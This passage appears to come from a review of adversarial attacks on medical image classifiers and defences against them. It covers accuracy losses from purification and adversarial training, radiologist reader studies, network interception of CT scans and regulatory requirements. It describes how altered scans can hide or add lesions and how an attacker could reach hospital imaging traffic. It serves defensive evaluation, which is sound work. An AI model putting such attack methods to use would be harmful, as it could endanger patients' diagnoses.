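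Speeding up purification can also reduce clean accuracy. Cutting the reverse process from 100 steps to 10 lowered *ADBM*'s clean accuracy from 90.5% to 84.8% with the standard sampler, which adds fresh random noise at every step. With a sampler that adds no fresh noise, accuracy fell only from 93.5% to 92.2%, but that sampler was less robust than the standard one at 100 steps. A hospital that shortens the process to save time should retest accuracy on clean scans.

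On photographs, purification still tends to reduce clean accuracy less than adversarial training does. *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models* (2025) reports an average fall of 8.62% with purification, smaller than the fall with adversarial training. Purification also reduced clean accuracy less on the lymph-node patches, although the two classifiers there had different designs. Ankile and colleagues published results at other noise levels only for attacked patches, so their study does not show how quickly clean accuracy would fall if a stronger attack required more noise.

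*Divide and Conquer* tries to avoid the compromise by adding the most noise to the regions the classifier relies on and less to the rest. That makes sense for a photograph of a dog, whose shape survives heavy noise. But in a scan with one small lesion, a good classifier relies on the lesion, so the method would add the most noise to the part of the image needed for the diagnosis.

### Whether small and rare findings suffer most

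The earlier idealised purifier gives an idea of how steeply the risk rises as lesions get smaller. With 10% noise variance and a lesion in 1% of training scans, the results for a contrast of 0.05 are:

| Lesion size in pixels | Lesions kept after purification |
|---|---|
| 5×5 | 7% |
| 10×10 | 49% |
| 20×20 | 98% |

Pixel noise averages out over a large lesion, but much less over a small one. The smaller the lesion, the more the purifier's output depends on how common similar lesions were in training, so small, rare lesions are at the greatest risk. These calculations assume a perfect purifier. Real ones could do better or worse, but the ordering by size should hold because the noise itself causes it.

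Adversarial training also makes rare diseases harder to classify for another reason, which is that the network has few examples from which to learn features that survive an attack. Han and colleagues' pneumonia results are consistent with this, subject to the reservation about the test set. Outside medicine, *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) reports that adversarial training lowers average accuracy and widens the differences in accuracy between classes. Researchers have traced these wider differences to three causes that are common in medical data: classes that are inherently harder, differences in how features are distributed between groups, and biases from pretraining.

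Developers sometimes give more weight in training to a group with few examples so that the classifier serves it better. This can make the classifier less robust for that group by leaving its images closer to the decision boundary, where a smaller perturbation can flip the diagnosis. A team that corrects for an under-represented group of patients and also trains adversarially should measure clean and robust accuracy for that group after both steps.

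Even when groups have similar average results, a system can serve some patients in them very badly. *DuetMoE* (2026), which concerns fairness rather than attacks, therefore also measures how well a system outlines anatomy for the patient at the 25th percentile of each group. Its method raised that score by up to 11.5 points over the best earlier method. Researchers who test a defence could report the same figure on clean images, with and without the defence. None of the medical defence studies discussed here does so, and none breaks down clean losses by age, sex or ethnic group.

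### Calibration

A classifier is well calibrated if, among patients to whom it gives a 30% probability of disease, about 30% have it. Doctors need good calibration when they use the probability to decide on a biopsy, and a defence can disturb it without changing any diagnosis. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues came closest to measuring calibration, using the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for disease, 0 for none), so lower is better. On X-rays, the ordinary and adversarially trained networks both scored considerably worse when the contrast changed, so resistance to attacks did not extend to a different scanner setting. The combined method kept a low score on both clean and high-contrast X-rays.

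However, the Brier score measures both calibration and how well a classifier separates ill patients from healthy ones. If half the patients are ill, a classifier that gives everyone a 50% risk is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.25. Another that gives every ill patient 80% and every healthy one 20% scores 0.04, although its probabilities are far too cautious. A defence could therefore improve the Brier score while making calibration worse. A plot of predicted against observed risk, with the defence switched on, would show this.

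### Three more missed cancers

Suppose a screening programme examines 10,000 people, 1% of whom have cancer. A classifier with 90% sensitivity finds 90 of the 100 cancers. If a defence lowers sensitivity to 87%, the classifier misses three more cancers for every 10,000 people screened, even if no one ever attacks it.

The fall in sensitivity lowers overall accuracy by 0.03 percentage points, or three errors in 10,000 patients. AUC reflects it only slightly better. If the scores of healthy and ill patients are normally distributed with equal variance and the classifier wrongly flags 10% of healthy people, AUC falls from 0.965 to 0.956. This drop of 0.009 is not much larger than the 0.006 that adversarial training caused on kidney slides.

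The programme could lower the classifier's threshold to restore 90% sensitivity. On the same curves, it would then wrongly flag 13% of healthy people instead of 10%, or 297 more people. Whether that is better than missing three cancers depends on what follows a false alarm, but the defence adds errors at either threshold.

Average scores change less when a defence harms only a few patients. The AUC for a disease is an average over everyone who has it. If 5% of cancers are very small and a filter reduces the AUC for those from 0.85 to 0.50, which is chance level, the overall AUC falls by less than 0.02. Averaging over 14 diseases shrinks the change further, since a fall of 0.14 for one disease lowers the mean by only 0.01.

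An ordinary test set is also too small to detect such a loss. With 100 cancers, a measured sensitivity of 90% has a margin of error of about six points, twice the three-point loss. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 87% between two separate groups, researchers would need about 1,800 cancers in each. Running the classifier with and without the defence on the same patients would require fewer cancers, and a team can make this comparison for a filter or a purifier without retraining.

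Attacks would have to be fairly common to justify missing three extra cancers per 10,000 people. Suppose that attempts to hide a cancer always succeed against the undefended classifier, and that the defended one still finds 75% of attacked cancers. If a share q of the cancers is attacked, the undefended classifier finds 90 − 90q of the 100 cancers and the defended one finds 87 − 12q. The defended classifier therefore finds more cancers only if q is above 3.8%. Nobody knows the true rate. Attacks by clinics that exaggerate disease to bill for more treatment would not count towards q, because they do not hide cancers.

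## Reader studies and evidence from clinical practice

A clinician who reads the scan alongside the classifier could provide a further defence without reducing accuracy on clean images. Few studies have tested this directly. Most asked clinicians an easier question, such as whether an image looks genuine or whether a heat map highlights the right area.

### Radiologists' ratings of saliency maps

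A saliency map colours each pixel by how strongly a small change to it would affect the classifier's loss. Han and colleagues asked six radiologists to rate such maps for 100 images from each of their three data sets. A score of 0 meant that the highlighted areas were unrelated to the disease, and 5 meant that they pointed to it clearly. The table gives the mean scores.

| Images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Dual batch normalisation |
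|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.57 | 2.20 | 2.69 |
| Knee MRI | 0.49 | 0.74 | 2.17 |
| Lung CT | 0.47 | 2.32 | 2.50 |

Adversarial training improves the maps because it penalises the sum of the absolute gradients over all pixels. The worst small perturbation raises the loss by about ε·‖∇L‖₁, which is this sum multiplied by the perturbation budget ε. Reducing the sum leaves most pixels with a gradient near zero, so the few that matter stand out. Extra training images alone do not have this effect. When one radiologist rated 100 X-ray maps from networks trained with random noise, the mean ratings were 1.14 and 1.35, compared with 2.14 for adversarial training.

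Even the best maps were only moderately useful. On the rating scale, 2 means a doubtful match with the disease and 3 means a definite but partial match. Han and colleagues do not establish whether the maps make radiologists more accurate.

The radiologists judged explanations, not diagnoses under attack, so their ratings also don't measure security. Ordinary adversarial training is meant to make a network robust, but it barely improved the maps on knee MRI. Dual batch normalisation scored highest, but its clean layers may have almost no protection.

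Clinicians may not be able to spot an attack from a map either. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues used a different kind of map, Grad-CAM, which highlights whole regions. Under attack, the ResNet's map spread over larger and possibly irrelevant areas, which an alert pathologist might notice, but the vision transformer's map did not visibly change.

### When a doctor notices the perturbation

The visibility thresholds in the kidney-slide study come from a single doctor. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues attacked three image tiles with PGD, each at 50 strengths from 0 to 0.5, and asked the doctor, who did not know the strengths, whether any noise was visible. They fitted a curve to the answers and estimated the threshold at 0.19 (48/255) for noise computed on the ResNet and 0.13 (33/255) for noise computed on the transformer. The transformer's noise follows the edges of its image patches, which may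 make it easier to see.

Both thresholds are at least four times the retinal benchmark's largest budget, 8/255. But they come from only three tiles of busy, stained tissue, so they can't be applied to X-rays, which have smooth areas where noise is easier to see. Pal and colleagues describe FGSM noise on their chest X-rays as conspicuous and PGD noise as weaker but still visible, but they don't state the budgets. Someone would have to repeat the test on X-rays with several radiologists before calling any budget invisible there.

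Pal and colleagues also checked whether their diffusion attack changed a clinician's reading. The reading stayed the same for 95.9% of the altered X-rays in the two-class task and 73.8% in the multi-disease task. They do not report the number of images, so 95.9% could mean 47 of 49 or 470 of 490. They refer to one clinician and call for more radiologists in future work.

They describe no control in which the clinician read the same unaltered X-ray twice. People sometimes change their minds on a second reading, especially with 15 possible labels, so part of the 26.2% that changed may have nothing to do with the attack. The two-class result is better evidence that an altered X-ray can mislead a classifier and still look the same to a doctor.

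### Radiologists looking for altered scans

Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, tested mammograms in which a GAN had added or removed cancerous tissue. The alterations changed the classifier's answer in 69.1% of the cases it had originally got right. The classifier missed 42 of the 44 cancers it had previously found and reported cancer in 209 of the 319 images it had correctly called negative.

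Five breast-imaging specialists looked at 436 mammograms, half of them altered, and labelled each one "real", "not real" or "unsure". They next studied 100 altered images beside the originals, with the differences displayed, and then judged 440 new images.

| Experience | Altered images spotted, before training | After training | Real images recognised, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
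| 14 years | 29% | 30% | 94% | 85% |
| 13 years | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
| 12 years | 35% | 51% | 100% | 97% |
| 7 years | 71% | 70% | 94% | 95% |
| Under 1 year | 44% | 27% | 61% | 65% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the training helped the four more experienced readers with little or no drawback. The table clearly supports this only for the reader with 12 years' experience. The reader with 13 years spotted more altered images afterwards, but she also rejected half of the real ones, so she had mostly become more suspicious. After the training, the least experienced reader did slightly worse than guessing.

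Half the images in the test were altered, whereas in a hospital almost none would be. If an attacker altered one mammogram in 1,000, readers as good as the one with seven years' experience would catch 71 of the 100 altered images among 100,000 mammograms. They would also raise about 6,000 false alarms, more than a hospital could investigate. However, the readers in the study saw single images at reduced resolution, without the patient's earlier mammograms. Comparison with those could expose a tumour that appeared or vanished implausibly.

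In *CT-GAN* (2019), Mirsky and colleagues gave radiologists a more realistic task. Three radiologists and a prize-winning lung cancer program read 80 complete chest CT scans. The radiologists did not know that a GAN had added nodules to 30 of the scans and removed every nodule from another 30. The paper reports that the added nodules fooled the readers 99.2% of the time and the removals 95.8%, but its table shows a lower rate for removals, with cancer missed in 107 of 120 readings (89%). The radiologists thought that a third of the added cancers needed immediate surgery or a biopsy.

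The radiologists then read 20 more scans after learning about the attack. Additions still succeeded 70% of the time and removals 90%. These figures are rough because there were only five scans of each kind, but they don't suggest that a warning is enough. One of the radiologists did better against cruder forgeries, which the attackers made by pasting in a nodule from another patient. He or she identified all ten fakes but also rejected three of the ten genuine scans.

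### Whether a reader catches an attack that leaves the image looking normal

Zhou and colleagues argue, but did not test, that invisible noise is easier to catch than altered anatomy because the classifier's wrong answer contradicts what the radiologist can see. This is plausible when a classifier labels a large tumour as healthy tissue, if the radiologist forms an opinion before seeing the label. Dietrich, Gong and Patlas (2025), in *Adversarial artificial intelligence in radiology*, warn that radiologists may not be able to perceive an attack.

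Disagreement between a radiologist and the classifier doesn't reveal an attack. If the classifier is wrong on 10% of ordinary scans and one scan in 1,000 is an attack, the radiologist sees about 100 ordinary errors for every malicious one. The patient may still be safe, because the radiologist can overrule the classifier without knowing why it failed, but the hospital won't learn that somebody is tampering with its scans.

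The safeguard disappears when nobody reads the scan independently. A classifier that sorts scans by urgency can put an attacked scan at the bottom of the list, and an insurer may approve a claim from the classifier's output alone. Some outputs also can't be checked by eye. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues give the example of a network that predicts a cancer's response to therapy, where a pathologist can't see from the slide that the prediction is wrong and the harm appears only later.

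A human reader is therefore a reasonable safeguard when the finding is visible and the reader examines the scan without relying on the classifier. Many of the fraud scenarios that first made adversarial attacks a concern do not meet these conditions.

### Clinicians reading filtered or rebuilt images

No published study appears to have asked clinicians to diagnose from images processed by a defence. The closest is *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis* (Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2022), which studied blurring. Ten radiologists read 720 mammogram exams, each at one of nine settings from no filtering to a severe Gaussian low-pass filter. Each radiologist saw each exam only once, so they could not draw on memory of a sharper version.

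Filtering made it harder for the radiologists to separate malignant microcalcifications from harmless findings, but it had almost no effect on their reading of soft-tissue lesions, such as masses. This agrees with the worked example in which a small filter erased a microcalcification, and it suggests that a department could do harm by using a filter meant for one task on another. The evidence is limited because the exams included only 26 malignant microcalcifications, and at each setting the ten radiologists together made only about 29 readings of them.

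Filtering mammograms made the neural networks in Makino and colleagues' study worse on both soft-tissue lesions and microcalcifications. On soft-tissue lesions, the networks relied on fine detail that the radiologists ignored, much of it outside the areas that radiologists had marked as suspicious. An attacker can alter such detail without changing what a radiologist looks at. After training on filtered images, the networks separated malignant from other soft-tissue cases about as well as they had without filtering, but filtering still hurt them on microcalcifications. Pooling the two lesion types made radiologists and networks look about equally sensitive to filtering, although they differed on soft-tissue lesions. A developer who filters mammograms should therefore retrain the classifier and test each lesion type separately.

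Purification has even less evidence from readers. In *High-resolution synthesis of high-density breast mammograms*, two radiologists and a surgical oncologist judged whether each of 180 mammograms was real. Half were low-density mammograms that a GAN had redrawn as high-density ones. The study tested whether redrawn images look realistic, but a realistic image can still lack the patient's lesion. A useful study would have radiologists diagnose the same patients from original and purified scans, several weeks apart, and would measure how many lesions vanished or appeared.

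A hospital can avoid part of the risk by sending the filtered or purified copy only to the classifier and showing the clinician the original. If the defence has erased a lesion, the clinician can still find it.

### Access to hospital scans

An attack on a stored or transmitted scan requires access to the hospital's systems. *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* reports that imaging systems have the most security problems of any connected medical devices, mainly because of user habits and outdated infrastructure. DICOM, the standard format and protocol for medical images, was developed before cybersecurity was a serious concern.

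Mirsky and colleagues demonstrated the problem at a hospital that had given them permission. They took 30 seconds to install a small computer between a CT scanner and the network that carries scans to the archive. They connected to it wirelessly from the waiting room. They then scanned a medical dummy. The scan crossed the network twice, and their device could read it both times, even though one of the connections was supposed to be encrypted. The hospital's software supplier, which had more than 2,000 installations worldwide, told them that its customers did not encrypt this traffic.

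The demonstration shows that an outsider could reach the scans, but it did not involve a patient's scan or an attack on a classifier in use at the hospital. It dates from 2019, so a particular hospital may be better protected now.

Access of this kind would also make very small perturbations practical, even ones that would vanish in an 8-bit file. The original mammograms in the study by Zhou and colleagues had 16 bits per pixel, or 65,536 brightness levels, so a perturbation budget of 0.0015 equals about 98 levels.

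Mirsky and colleagues recommend encryption and, above all, a digital signature that the scanner adds to each file. Any later change to the file makes the signature invalid. The DICOM standard already allows signatures, though Mirsky and colleagues had never seen a hospital use them. A signature doesn't alter the image, so it can't reduce clean accuracy, but it doesn't help if the attacker controls the scanner's computer, or if a clinic photographs a mole with an ordinary camera and edits the picture before submitting it.

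### Commercial products and the lack of recorded attacks

The attack studies discussed so far used research models, not products that hospitals can buy. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues mention, but did not test, two commercial programs that predict cancer survival from slides. They presume that both use convolutional networks, the design they found easier to attack. A commercial product may be harder to attack because its parameters are secret, or easier because nobody has checked it for weaknesses.

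Approved products can fail for reasons unrelated to disease. Makino and colleagues cite a skin cancer classifier, approved as a medical device in Europe, that had learned to associate surgeons' ink marks with melanoma. Its false positive rate rose by 40% in an external test. Nobody had tried to fool the classifier, but an attacker could easily exploit its reaction to ink.

None of the work discussed here, from the *Science* article of 2019 to the studies of 2026, documents a real adversarial attack on a clinical image classifier. This is weak evidence that none has happened, because the perturbation is invisible and a hospital that keeps only the altered file has nothing to compare it with. The wrong diagnosis also looks like any other error. A classifier that is wrong on 10% of 10,000 scans a year makes about 1,000 errors, and chance alone typically moves that number by 30, so twenty successful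 attacks would not be noticeable in the total.

Incident reports would not necessarily reveal attacks. More than 80% of the adverse events reported to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for machine-learning devices concern missing or faulty input data, and an attack could easily end up in that category. An insurer that discovers a fraud may also prefer to settle it quietly.

The lack of reports probably reflects weak incentives as well as poor detection. Few payments depend on a classifier alone, and a dishonest clinic can bill for a procedure it never performed without knowing how to make an adversarial image. Attacks would become more attractive if insurers automated more of their decisions.

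A hospital could get better evidence by auditing its own archive. If it compared the scans of 100 patients who turned out to have cancer with protected originals and found no changes, it could be 95% confident that attackers had altered fewer than about 3% of such scans. In the earlier screening example, the defence found more cancers than it lost only if attackers targeted over 3.8% of such scans. The audit could show that this defence would lose more cancers than it found at that hospital, at least during the period audited.

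### What the FDA and the EU ask for

The FDA deals with attacks on classifiers in two guidance documents. Its draft guidance on AI-enabled device software, published in January 2025, lists model evasion, in which someone alters an input to cause a wrong classification, among the threats that manufacturers should consider. In its cybersecurity guidance for medical devices, revised in June 2025, the FDA asks manufacturers to model the threats to a device and submit the results of security tests, including penetration tests and tests with malformed input.

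Such tests are mainly meant to find ways to break into software or make it crash. An adversarial X-ray is a valid file, so a device could pass every test and still give the wrong diagnosis. Neither document requires adversarial training, denoising or purification, and neither specifies an attack, a perturbation budget or a minimum robust accuracy. FDA guidance is also not legally binding.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act is binding and mentions adversarial examples by name. It requires high-risk AI systems to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their outputs. Where appropriate, manufacturers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to inputs designed to make a model fail. A classifier is generally high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs an independent assessment before sale. The article doesn't prescribe a defence or a test, and leaves the European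 Commission to encourage benchmarks. Because detection and response count as measures, a manufacturer might rely partly on signed files or a detector instead of a more robust network.

These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the start dates for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The later date applies to AI in products that already need approval under EU safety law, including medical devices.

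Without a required perturbation budget, a manufacturer can choose one that its product passes. The undefended ResNet for kidney slides did worse than guessing at a budget of 0.38/255, but even this model would look reassuring in an application for approval that reported only its results at the smallest budget studied.
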